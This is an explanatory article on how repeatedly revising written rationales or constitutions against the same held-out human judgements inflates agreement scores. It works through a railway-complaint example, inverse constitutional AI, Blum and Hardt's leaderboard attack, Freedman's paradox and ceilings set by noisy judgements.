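# Overfitting held-out human judgements by testing rationales against them repeatedly

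## What it means to test a reason against judgements set aside

A rationale is a written principle, or a short list of principles, offered as the reason behind a set of human approvals. AI developers use such principles to steer the models they train, and researchers look for them in large collections of human preferences, which record what people chose but not why. An investigator can test a rationale by setting some approvals aside before anyone writes it, then counting how many of them it predicts. This works well once, but if the investigator keeps revising the rationale after each result and retesting it on the same approvals, the rationale ends up fitting chance features of that sample and its score is too high.

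Suppose a railway company answers complaints by letter, and each reader on a panel marks the replies as ones they approve or disapprove of. Each mark is called an *approval*, even if the reader disapproves. An approval is one recorded human judgement, either of a single item (approve or disapprove) or between two items (this one rather than that one). Someone reads a few hundred approvals and writes a *rationale*: "Readers approve of a reply that admits the fault and tells the customer what happens next." Another 400 approvals, which the writer has not seen, form the *held-out set*. The size of this set is n, so here n = 400.

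The *executor* is the person or model that applies the written rationale to each case and outputs a predicted approval. Here, the executor decides whether each reply admits the fault or only regrets the inconvenience. If the predictions match the reader's marks on 288 of the 400 replies, the *held-out agreement* is 72%.

The *true agreement* is the number that matters. It is the share of new approvals that the same rationale, with the same executor, would predict correctly if the complaints and readers were similar and the instructions were the same. A panel of railway staff would probably give a different true agreement, and the 72% can't be used to estimate it. The 72% also means little without a baseline. If readers approve of 70% of all replies, a rule that always predicts approval is already right 70% of the time.

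### Why a single test is trustworthy

Nobody can observe true agreement directly, but one test on 400 approvals pins it down fairly well, provided the rationale and the executor were fixed before the test. Each held-out approval is then like one toss of a biased coin, which comes up "correct" with a probability equal to the true agreement. Held-out agreement is the share of correct tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a share can stray from the probability behind it. For any distance t, the chance that held-out and true agreement differ by t or more is at most

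2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for t gives the 95% margin:

t = √( ln(40) / (2n) ).

At n = 400 the margin is √(3.689 / 800), or about 6.8 percentage points. The railway's rationale had 72% agreement, so we can claim that its true agreement is between about 65% and 79%. Claims made this way are wrong at most one time in twenty. Halving the margin to 3.4 points takes four times as many approvals, or 1,600. The usual textbook approximation gives a narrower margin, at most 4.9 points at n = 400. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for every n and every value of the true agreement.

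The calculation holds regardless of the rationale's quality or origin, provided nobody used these 400 approvals to choose it. If the writer had tried fifty wordings against the approvals and kept the best, the 72% would be the highest of fifty scores, and the formula for a single rationale chosen in advance would no longer apply.

The 6.8-point margin of error also assumes that the marks are independent. If one reader supplied forty of the 400, those forty carry less information than marks from forty different people, and the real margin is wider.

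### A pipeline that writes rationales from choices

In constitutional AI, a training method, people write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model gives feedback according to it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead start from the judgements and look for the principles. Their approvals are choices between two replies to the same prompt. They define the task as finding, among all constitutions up to a certain length, the one with which a language model reproduces the largest share of the original choices. In the railway example's terms, the constitution is the rationale and the language model is the executor.

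Their algorithm has five steps.

1. Propose. A prompt gives a language model one pair of replies together with the human choice, and asks for principles that would explain it. These come out as instructions such as "select the more polite output". By default two different prompts do this for every pair, so the candidates pile up quickly.
2. Cluster. Many candidates are near-copies of each other. An embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a standard clustering method (k-means) groups those that lie close together.
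3. Remove duplicates. The algorithm keeps one principle from each cluster, picked at random.
4. Test. For every remaining principle and every pair, a language model outputs a vote: first reply, second reply, or not relevant. The algorithm compares the votes with the human choices and counts the correct, the incorrect and the irrelevant ones.
5. Filter. Principles that do not help go out, and so do those that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. The algorithm ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and the top few become the constitution.

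A language model then receives the constitution and a pair of replies, without the label showing which one people chose, and picks one. Agreement is the share of its picks that match the human choices.

Steps 4 and 5 matter most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, performance fell on every dataset they tried, and it was no better than guessing where the human labels ran against the model's own tendencies. But these steps keep a principle because it fits the approvals at hand. Agreement measured on those same approvals will be inflated, so a fair test of the constitution needs pairs the algorithm has never used.

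For that trial the researchers used AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs that four people had each judged. They ran it six times, each time drawing 65 pairs at random to write the constitution and another 65 to test it. On the ordinary labels, OpenAI's model GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one. This is not very surprising, since developers already train such models on human preferences. The researchers therefore also flipped every label to simulate people with the opposite preferences. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the test labels without a constitution and 66% with one. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for writing and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

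On 65 pairs the Hoeffding margin is almost 17 points, so the exact figures from the small run deserve little weight, but gaps of 39 and 27 points are too large to be an accident of sampling. The result on the ordinary labels matters more for anyone testing rationales on replies to complaints, because a language model already has a fair idea of what people like in such replies. If the model used as executor scores 72% both with and without the rationale, the score reflects what it already knew. Running the executor once without a rationale checks for this and takes little compute.

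Some of the experiments had no held-out set. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using 9 choices from one user and 12 from the other. They also wrote group constitutions from 30 and 80 choices in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from many countries. They scored each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it. They acknowledge that this may overfit, and accept it because they aimed to describe the data they had. That seems reasonable, but the scores don't estimate how well the constitutions would agree with new choices.

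### Asking people for their criteria

The principles in that pipeline are a model's guesses about why people chose as they did. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked people for their reasons directly. They recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, each of whom saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects such as universal basic income. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt, then rated six criteria supplied by the researchers from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria, so the reasons came partly from participants and partly from the researchers.

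After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. The researchers released them as CoVal-full, along with a shorter version, CoVal-core, that keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. A reply's score under CoVal-core is the share of the criteria it satisfies. Under CoVal-full, each satisfied criterion counts in proportion to its average rating, with somewhat more weight if many people rated it. Each prompt has its own small rationale, and the scoring rule is part of the executor.

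The participants had written their criteria after seeing the replies, so the original rankings could not serve as a clean test. Hitzig and colleagues therefore ran a second study on 140 of the prompts with 982 raters, of whom 685 had taken part before and 297 were new. For each prompt, raters ranked three replies: the crowd's original favourite, a version of it that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only for general helpfulness. When the scores put one reply above another, individual raters, old and new alike, did the same a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores' order for two replies matched the crowd's average ranking 75% of the time for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core. The 60% figure is the closer match to held-out agreement, because an approval is one person's judgement. The crowd's average is easier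 to predict because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people.

On the original replies, the same comparison with the average ranking had given only 61% and 58%. Scores normally drop when a test moves to new data, but these rose. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two studies are hard to compare, since the first used four replies with widely spread scores and the second used three with closer scores. The rise is therefore not evidence that the criteria were not overfitted. The second test was also not entirely fresh, because returning raters had already ranked one of the three replies and a model had written another to suit the criteria. Using new raters avoids only the first of these problems.

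### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the railway's rationale passes, at 72% against a sensible baseline. That result would not support the conclusion that readers approve of replies *because* the replies admit the fault and say what happens next.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two constitutions with little in common agree with held-out judgements about equally often. Clifford and colleagues ran the inverse constitutional method twice on PRISM, once with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and once with GPT-4o-mini, and tested both constitutions on 400 held-out pairs. Agreement was 65.7% for one and 66.0% for the other, a difference of about one pair. The DeepSeek constitution favours replies that express understanding of the user's concern, attend to relationships and stay in character. The GPT-4o-mini constitution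 favours replies that invite the user to elaborate, avoid repetition and give practical advice, for instance on cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their scores were so close, so the case shows that different constitutions can score alike, but not how often they do.

Two rationales can tie even though they are right about different replies. With only two possible verdicts, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so if their totals are equal, each is right on half of the replies they disagree about. In that case, neither accounts for all the judgements, and those replies are the place to look for a better rationale.

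The other kind of tie is harder to break. A rival rationale for the railway might be that readers approve of a reply that gives a date by which the customer will hear again. If the company's better letter-writers admit faults and give dates in the same letters, the two rationales make the same prediction for nearly every reply, and 4,000 approvals would separate them hardly better than 400. Separating them would take an experiment in which someone writes letters that do only one of the two things and shows them to readers.

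Findeis and colleagues claim no causal link between a constitution and how annotators actually made their choices, and they note that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. One of their results shows that a principle can predict choices and still be an unlikely reason for them. They scored a list of suspected biases on some 13,000 choices. On PRISM, the principle of selecting the reply that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of the pairs and matched the human choice on 57.7% of those. Over more than 7,000 pairs, that is clearly better than guessing. Presumably few annotators set out to reward a lack of brevity, and long replies may simply contain more of what people wanted.

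Clifford and colleagues argue that a score measures a constitution and its executor together, because different executors can make different predictions from the same written principles.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued over a version of this test since the nineteenth century. A theory *accommodates* an observation if its author used that observation to build the theory, and *predicts* it if the author did not. The railway's rationale accommodates the few hundred approvals its writer read and predicts, well or badly, the 400 set aside.

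It is not obvious why the difference should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts the objections of John Stuart Mill, who thought that successful predictions mainly impress the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes, who held that a guess gains nothing from happening to come before the evidence. They have a point, since the sentence about admitting faults has the same true agreement with human judgements whenever it was written.

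A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, from the same entry, suggests an answer. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out right. Both have put forward the same theory, yet almost anyone would bet on the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss, because the 99 correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method, while the first person's recital is evidence only of a good memory. Philosophers call roughly this position weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction matters only because it is evidence of something else that matters.

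Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it comes without a guard against overfitting, which means matching accidents of a sample that will not recur in the next one. Some accommodation is harmless. For example, someone might draw a large number of tickets from an urn, find that 30% are black, and conclude that about 30% of all the tickets in the urn are black. This hypothesis is built entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well because there was only one number to adjust.

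A constitution leaves far more room for overfitting. Clifford and colleagues built constitutions of 30 principles by adding, at each step, the principle that most improved the accuracy of a majority vote of the principles on the training pairs. Averaged over three datasets and six models, the vote was right on 69.5% of the training pairs and 60.7% of the test pairs. When a language model applied the same principles, its accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. The selection had used the vote's accuracy but not the language model's choices, so the vote's larger drop is what one would expect from Hitchcock and Sober.

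Philosophers call evidence *use-novel* for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it. The 400 approvals in the drawer are use-novel for the railway's first rationale. After seeing the 72% result, the writer thinks it a little low and changes a phrase. The same 400 approvals are no longer fully use-novel for this second rationale, even though the writer still hasn't read any of them.

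## How repeated revision fits a rationale to the test set

Someone who changes a phrase after seeing a score of 72% has started a loop. They test a rationale on the held-out set, look at the result, revise the rationale and test it again. The *reviser* is the person, program or AI agent that rewrites the rationale. A *query* is one test of one rationale, together with the answer the reviser gets back, which may be only the score or may include the replies that the rationale got wrong. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), the same loop, with a model in place of the rationale, has become the standard way of doing experiments in machine learning.

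On the railway's 400 approvals, a hundred queries can inflate a worthless rationale's score by 6 points or by 15, depending on how the reviser uses the answers. A single query can inflate it by more than 15 points if it also returns a list of failures.

### Where the independence goes

The railway's writer changed the phrase because of the 72% score, which came from the 400 approvals. If the sample had contained a slightly different 400 and the score had been 76%, the writer might have left the phrase alone. The second rationale therefore depends on the approvals, even though nobody cheated or trained a model on them.

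Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write this dependence as a formula for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions many times and see a score each time. Applied to rationales, the t-th one is

fₜ = A(f₁, R₁, …, fₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁).

Here f₁ is the first rationale, R₁ is its score, and A is whatever method the reviser uses. Every score is computed on the held-out set, so any rationale revised in response to a score depends partly on that set, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

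One revision inflates held-out agreement only slightly. Suppose the old and new wordings make different predictions for 30 of the 400 replies, and that in the long run each would be right on half of such replies, so their true agreement is the same. On these particular 30, one of them will usually be ahead, just as 30 coin tosses seldom give exactly 15 heads. The writer keeps the new wording if it scores higher and otherwise goes back to the old one. This adds 2.2 correct predictions on average, counting zero when the old wording stays, so held-out agreement rises by an average of about half a percentage point while true agreement doesn't change. *Adaptive overfitting* is the part of held-out agreement above true agreement that arises, as here, because someone chose rationales based on earlier results on the same held-out set.

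### Keeping the best of a hundred

The mildest form of repeated testing is to write all the rationales before testing any of them, then keep the one that scores best. To see how much luck alone contributes, suppose there are a hundred rationales and all are worthless. One might be "Readers approve of a reply if the customer's surname has an even number of letters", and the others would use equally irrelevant features that about half of all replies have. Each rule would be right about half the time on new replies, whatever fraction of those replies readers approve of.

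On 400 approvals, the scores of these rules scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 400), or 2.5 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the centre. The expected best score is therefore 50 + 2.51 × 2.5, or about 56%, though that rule's true agreement is still 50%. Even with 10,000 worthless rules, the expected best score is just under 60%. Fifty rewordings of one sensible sentence would gain less than fifty independent rules, because the rewordings make the same prediction for most replies.

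There is a simple correction for this. The chance that at least one of k rationales strays from its true agreement by t or more can't exceed the sum of the k separate chances. Blum and Hardt add up Hoeffding's bound in this way and get

2k · exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 0.05 gives a margin of √( ln(40k) / (2n) ). With 400 approvals, the margin is 6.8 points for a single rationale and 10.2 points for 100, so a rationale that scores 56% by luck is well within the margin for 100. Testing 10,000 rationales widens it only to 12.7 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that statisticians have developed several techniques for this problem, which work when the analyst knows the full list of analyses before collecting the data.

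### Combining a hundred guesses

The same hundred worthless rules do much more damage if the reviser uses all the scores instead of only the highest.

1. Test each rule on the held-out set.
2. Keep a rule if it scores 50% or more. If it scores less, invert it, so that readers now supposedly approve when the surname has an *odd* number of letters.
3. Write a new rationale: readers approve of a reply when most of the adjusted rules predict approval.

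A random rule's accuracy differs from 50% by about 2.0 points on average. (The standard deviation is 2.5 points, and the average distance from the centre of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0.) Inverting the rules that score below 50% puts them the same distance above it, so the adjusted rules are right on about 52% of the 400 replies on average.

Now take any one of those replies. With 100 rules, the expected number of correct votes is 52, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right when the count is above 50, which is 0.4 standard deviations below the expected 52. The probability of this is Φ(0.4), or about 65%, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z standard deviations above its centre. With 400 rules the expected count is 208 and the standard deviation is 10. The gap is now 0.8 standard deviations, and Φ(0.8) is about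 79%. In general, the rules' average lead over an even split grows in proportion to k while the standard deviation grows only as √k, so that

held-out agreement ≈ Φ( 0.8 √(k/n) ).

The adjusted rules still do no better than chance on new replies, because inverting a random guess gives another random guess. The vote's true rate of agreement with the human judgements is therefore 50%.

| Worthless rules tested (n = 400) | Expected score of the best rule | Expected score of the majority vote | True agreement of either |
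|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54.9% | 57.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 400 | 57.4% | 78.8% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 58.4% | 94.5% | 50% |

The factor of 0.8 also appears, as √(2/π), in an example from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). An analyst has n records of d attributes, all of them random noise. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average is above or below zero, then adds the attributes together, giving each one the sign of its average. The resulting model appears to have a strength of √(2/π) · √(d/n), but its true strength is zero. Dwork and colleagues stress that a single round of adaptivity is enough to cause this kind of failure. In the railway's case, the reviser could likewise write all hundred rules before the first test, so that only the hundred-and-first rationale would depend on any score.

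The reviser doesn't have to start from worthless rules either. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a worked example in code, begins with two existing entries to a competition, mixes them at random, keeps the mixtures that score above the average of the two and combines those by majority vote. In the railway example, two decent rationales might each score 72% and disagree about 100 of the 400 replies, with each right on 50 of those. The reviser makes 100 mixtures, using an irrelevant feature such as the complaint's reference number to decide which rationale to follow on each disputed reply. The reviser then keeps or inverts each mixture by score, as before. Only the 100 disputed replies matter, so n in the formula is 100 and the vote gets about 79 of them right instead of 50. Held-out agreement rises from 72% to 79%, but if the two rationales' true agreement is also 72%, the vote's true agreement is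 still 72%.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated contest modelled on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the hidden labels and shows that score publicly, then uses the rest for the final ranking. Their simulation had 12,000 random labels, with 4,000 behind the public score. They submitted random guesses, threw away those that were wrong more than half the time and took a majority vote of the others. (Throwing guesses away instead of inverting them wastes half the queries, so k/2 replaces k in the formula.)

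Blum and Hardt plotted the vote's error against the number of submissions, averaging over five runs. As submissions accumulated, the public error fell steadily further below 50%, while the error on the 8,000 labels not used for the public score stayed close to 50%. They also plotted results for the Ladder, their scoring method that reports only clear improvements. Its curve ran between the other two and showed only a small bias. By the formula, 1,000 submissions would bring the public accuracy to about 61%. The attacker doesn't need to know which 4,000 labels are the public ones. Blum and Hardt also prove that the attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n. That is 5 points for n = 400, so reporting whole percentages to the railway's reviser would make little difference.

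A reviser who sees exact scores can reach a perfect result even faster by changing the prediction for one reply at a time and querying again. Each change raises or lowers the score by 1/400, which reveals the reader's mark on that reply, so 401 queries are enough to learn all 400 marks. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give √(k/n) as the order of the worst-case excess when there are two possible labels, and prove that the worst case is milder when there are more. An approval has only two possible values, so the milder bound does not apply to tests of rationales.

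### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew a version of this problem long before online competitions existed. In 1983 David Freedman filled tables of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, treated one column as an outcome and used linear regression to predict it from the other 50. He then dropped the columns that looked unhelpful and refitted the equation to the rest.

Freedman did this ten times. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) repeated it 1,000 times, keeping a column if its p-value in the first regression was below 0.25. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real relationship.) With all 50 columns, the equation accounted for 50% of the variation in the outcome, which is about what 50 columns of noise will do in a table of 100 rows. The F-test, the standard test of the whole equation, gave an average p-value of 0.50. After the screening,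 the equation accounted for only 31% of the variation, but the average p-value was 0.011, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a real relationship.

The p-value falls because the F-test doesn't adjust for the screening. About a quarter of the columns (12 or 13) pass the first stage by luck. A dozen columns chosen in advance would explain about 12% of the variation, so 31% looks high by comparison. Both this procedure and the attack with the useless rules score each ingredient on the data, then combine the ones that happened to do well and judge the combination on the same data.

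Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, measured how such screening affects confidence intervals. They used 40 rows of data, 20 predictors unrelated to the outcome, and a stepwise procedure that adds and removes predictors according to their p-values. Over 10,000 runs, the 95% intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. The threshold for selection was a p-value of 0.15, and they point out that a threshold of 0.05 would have reduced the figure to 0%. A predictor would then be selected only if its interval excluded zero.

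### Why counting the tests doesn't help

A careful reviser might test the hundred useless rules and their majority vote, then apply the correction for 101 tests, which gives a margin of 10.2 points. Because the vote scored 65.5%, the reviser claims with 95% confidence that its true agreement is at least 55%, when it is actually 50%. With 400 rules, the corrected claim is even further from the truth, at least 67%, because the score rises by 13 points and the margin by less than one.

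The correction adds up the chances of error for a list of rationales that someone fixed before seeing any results. The hundred rules are on such a list, so the correction works for them, and very probably none of their scores is more than 10.2 points from 50%. The majority vote isn't on the list, because it depends on the results. If a few scores had fallen on the other side of 50%, the reviser would have inverted different rules and tested a different vote. The hundred rules can be kept or inverted in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so a valid correction would have to allow for every vote the reviser might have built, even though only one was tested.

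In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues describe adaptive analysis as a hidden multiple-comparisons problem whose size can grow exponentially. They call it the "garden of forking paths", a name borrowed from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) draws the same lesson from Freedman's paradox, that ordinary significance levels don't account for the many analyses a researcher could have chosen to run or leave out. Ullman points out in *Preventing Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the problem arises even when analysts apply significance tests and corrections for multiple comparisons exactly as the textbooks direct.

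Statisticians also have corrections for tests that arrive one at a time, as they do in a revision loop. But Dwork and colleagues note that these corrections require each test to keep its statistical properties whatever the earlier outcomes were. The majority vote breaks this requirement because the earlier scores inflate its score.

### Reading the failures

So far the reviser has seen only scores. In practice most people would also want to know which cases went wrong, and finding out is the fastest way to overfit. Approvals have only two possible values, so a reviser who knows which predictions failed can work out the reader's mark on every reply from a single query.

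The railway's rationale fails on 112 of the 400 replies. In one of them, the company admits that a seat was wet and says when it will be repaired. The rationale predicts approval, but the reader disapproved. The reviser adds the clause "except when the complaint is about a wet seat on an early train", and the executor now predicts this judgement correctly. Forty such clauses, each correcting one failed reply and affecting no other, raise held-out agreement from 72% to 82%, and 112 would raise it to 100%.

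The gain need not carry over to new replies. If the rationale's true agreement was 72% and the clauses are so narrow that they never apply again, true agreement stays at 72%. Slightly broader clauses can lower it. Suppose each clause applies to one new reply in 400, as it did in the sample, and the 40 failures reflected only quirks of individual readers. Together the clauses reverse the prediction for a tenth of new replies. The original rationale would have been right on 72% of those, so the reversed predictions are right on 28%. True agreement falls by 4.4 points, to about 68%, while the score on the held-out set has risen by 10 points.

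Reading failures is also one of the best ways to improve a rationale. The reviser might notice that 40 of the failed replies went to customers who had missed a funeral, and that readers disliked being told briskly what would happen next. A single clause for such cases adds the same 10 points as the 40 narrow clauses, but it is much more likely to hold for new complaints. If missed funerals had nothing to do with approval, a clause that applied to 40 replies should cover about 29 that the rationale already got right and only 11 that it got wrong. Covering 40 failures and no successes would be very unlikely by chance, even if the reviser had looked through a great many possible features. But the new score is 82% with either revision, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

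### How far honest revision goes

The majority vote's figures of 65% and 79% shouldn't be taken as estimates for ordinary practice, because nobody who wants to know why readers approve of letters would test surnames. They show how large the excess can be when the reviser sees only scores, so any guarantee meant to hold for every reviser has to allow for them. Most revisers will produce a smaller excess from scores alone. They do more than choose from a list written in advance, because they adapt each wording to the last result, but few would write a separate exception for every failure.

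The excess can grow large even when the writer has good intentions. Suppose the writer tries a new wording that changes the result on 30 replies, and keeps it only if it scores higher. As calculated above, this gains about half a point by luck each time. Thirteen such revisions, each affecting a different 30 replies, would add about 7 points. That is slightly more than the gain from picking the best of a hundred useless rules, and it takes only 14 queries, including one for the original wording. Revisions that keep affecting the same replies would add less.

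Other uses of the held-out set can seem just as innocent. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* gives examples such as tuning a model's settings, choosing which variables to include and deciding when to stop training. For a rationale, the equivalents are adjusting the executor's instructions, choosing which principles to keep and stopping as soon as the score passes 75%. A reviser could do all three without thinking of them as revisions, and a count of the wordings tried would not include them.

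Ignoring small gains reduces the effect of luck. If the writer adopts a new wording only when it gains at least 2 points, or 8 replies, the average luck per revision falls from 0.54 to 0.24 points. Blum and Hardt suggest that habits like this may explain why overfitting is sometimes mild, since people who use the held-out set only to check for a clear improvement are in effect applying the Ladder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. But a competition may have far more held-out labels than the railway has approvals. The one whose submissions Blum and Hardt analysed used 3,600 for its public score, nine times as many. With that many labels, luck adds 2 points to the score of the best of a hundred useless rules, rather than 6.

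## Why written rationales and human judgements are prone to this

A written rationale is easier to fit to a test set than most statistical models, because its writer can keep adding exceptions and its wording leaves many decisions to whoever applies it. The human judgements it has to predict are noisy, because people make mistakes and contradict themselves. They are also expensive to collect, so people tuning rubrics or prompts for model judges often have only a few dozen.

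### Exceptions as free parameters

A *free parameter* is a quantity that an analyst adjusts to fit the data. In *Biting Bullets*, the philosopher Daniel Greco describes a biologist who records 100 data points to predict how fast plants grow. A model with a few parameters fits the data loosely. A model with 100 parameters can fit every measurement exactly, but it predicts the next plant's growth poorly.

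A rationale in English has no stated number of parameters. When a writer adds an exception, they choose it from all the exceptions they could have written, and that choice fits the rationale to the data. The result can still look like a rule with one adjustment, as in "Readers approve of a reply that admits the fault, except when the customer was travelling with a child and the letter runs over a page."

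Suppose the railway's reviser can think of 40 features of a reply, each present in a little over a fifth of the replies and none related to approval. These features form 780 pairs, and a typical pair occurs together in about 20 of the 400 held-out replies. Adding an exception for one pair reverses the rationale's prediction on those 20. Since the rationale is right on 72% of replies, the exception will usually make its predictions less accurate. The exception helps only if the rationale is wrong on at least 11 of the 20, which has a probability of about 1%. With 780 pairs to try, about eight exceptions would still raise the held-out score by chance, and a reviser who can see the failures can find them all.

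Adding those eight exceptions raises held-out agreement by about 5 points, to 77%. But on new replies, they reverse about a third of the predictions, most of which were right, so true agreement falls from 72% to about 57%. Each exception would still read like an ordinary qualification, and a reason for it would be easy to think of afterwards.

Automatic revisers also tend to add text. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) report that when programs repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions, the instructions keep growing unless the program penalises length, because the model that proposes the edits mostly adds text. A length limit on rationales would prevent some of these additions, though it could also keep out a good exception like the one for missed funerals.

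### What the executor fills in

A rationale can be flexible even if it has no exceptions. For example, "Readers approve of a reply that treats the customer properly" is short, but the executor has to decide what counts as proper in each letter.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much predictions depend on the executor, the method used to apply a constitution's principles. They kept each constitution fixed and compared a language model's predictions with those of a majority vote of the principles. The two executors had test accuracies of 64.5% and 60.7%, but they made the same prediction on only 73.4% of the test pairs.

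When the two executors disagree, exactly one is right, so these figures imply that the language model alone was right on about 15% of the pairs and the vote alone on about 11%. Switching executors would therefore change more than a quarter of the predictions, although the two scores differ by less than 4 points.

They also tried three other ways to combine the same principles, such as following the most accurate principle that applies. Accuracy ranged from 58.0% to 64.5% across the five methods. A reviser who tried all five on a held-out set and reported the best would have queried the set five times without changing the rationale's wording.

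Language models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair of replies, they agreed about which reply it favoured roughly 72% of the time. Clifford and colleagues take this as evidence that a principle's meaning depends partly on the model reading it. That seems right, but a single model run twice gave the same answer only 80.5% of the time, so about 70% of the disagreement between models could be run-to-run variation.

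The reviser can also benefit from luck because the executor's predictions vary between runs. Suppose a second run changes 40 of the railway's 400 predictions, and each change is as likely to correct an error as to introduce one. The score then moves up or down by about 1.3 percentage points on average, though the rationale is the same. Someone who reruns the test after a disappointing result and keeps the better score is selecting on noise. Acharya and colleagues avoid this by scoring each candidate once and storing the result.

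### Rewriting principles from their failures

Clifford and colleagues also tested a way of making principles less vague, which they call ICAI+. It changes only the part of the inverse constitutional method that finds the principles:

1. Draw a calibration subset of up to 100 pairs from the training data.
2. Ask a language model for candidate principles, as in the original method.
3. Apply each candidate to the calibration pairs. Drop it if it is relevant to very few of them, or if it is right on less than 55% of those where it is relevant.
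4. If it is right on between 55% and 65%, show the model some pairs where the principle succeeded and some where it failed. Ask for a more general and less ambiguous version, and test that version in the same way.
5. Stop when there are 50 principles.

(The thresholds were 5 points higher in one of the 18 combinations of model and dataset.)

Step 4 is what the railway's writer does when reading the failed replies, except that the calibration pairs come from the training data, so the test set did not influence the wording. Some of the rewriting must still have been a response to noise. If a principle is relevant to 20 calibration pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is about 11 points, which is wider than the whole band that triggers a rewrite. But fitting the wording to noise in those pairs would not inflate the test score.

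With a language model as executor, accuracy on the test set rose only slightly, from 64.5% to 65.5%. Both averages have 95% intervals of about 2 points either way, so there may be no true gain. With the majority vote as executor, accuracy rose more, from 60.7% to 64.6%. The two executors also agreed on 78.4% of pairs, up from 73.4%, as one would expect if clearer principles leave the executor less to decide.

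The majority vote's drop from training to test also shrank, from 8.8 points to 5.6. However, the researchers chose the final 30 principles from 100 candidates under the old method and from only 50 under the new one, so they had fewer chances to find a lucky combination. The smaller pool could explain some of the improvement even if the rewritten principles were no less overfitted.

### How high a perfect rationale could score

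Noise in the judgements limits how well any rationale can predict them. Suppose each reader has a settled view of every reply, which is what they would say after careful thought. Suppose also that 10% of the recorded judgements misstate that view at random, because the reader was tired, skipped a line or pressed the wrong button. A perfect rationale, which predicts the settled view every time, would score about 90%.

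On 400 approvals, the standard error of that score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 points. A score of 94% is 4 points above the ceiling, or about 2.7 standard errors, and a perfect rationale would score that high by luck only about three times in a thousand. If 40 of the 400 marks are slips, a rationale that gets 376 right must match at least 16 of them. Nobody can predict random slips in new approvals, so either the reviser has fitted this sample's slips or people slip less than 10% of the time.

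To find out which, an investigator can ask the same people the same questions twice. If a proportion e of answers are slips and the slips are independent, the two answers match with probability

r = (1 − e)² + e²,

so that e = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports a small test of this sort. Five researchers in AI for chemistry graded answers from AstraZeneca's drug discovery assistant on four qualities, such as completeness and relevance. Five of the 35 questions were repeats, and the researchers gave the same grade both times in 82% of cases. For two-valued judgements, a match rate of 82% means 10% of answers are slips.

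That figure should not be used for the railway. The grades had three levels, and consistency about technical answers tells us little about consistency in moral judgements. The sample was also small. Five people grading five repeated questions on four qualities gives 100 pairs of grades, so the margin is at least 7.5 points either way. This range makes a large difference to the ceiling:

| Same verdict when asked twice | Recorded approvals that are slips | Score of a perfect rationale | A score of 94% on 400 approvals |
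|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 85% | 4.9 standard errors above |
| 82% | 10% | 90% | 2.7 standard errors above |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | slightly below |

A retest can also make people look too consistent, since some will remember their first answer.

The ceiling is lower still if readers disagree with each other. A rationale that makes one prediction per reply can at best predict the majority's verdict each time. If 95% of readers agree on each reply in one half of the set, and 65% agree on each reply in the other half, the ceiling is 80%, even if no reader ever makes a mistake.

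Predictable mistakes, however, don't lower the ceiling. If readers mark down letters in small type without realising it, a rationale that mentions type size can predict the lower marks, and the prediction will hold for new letters too.

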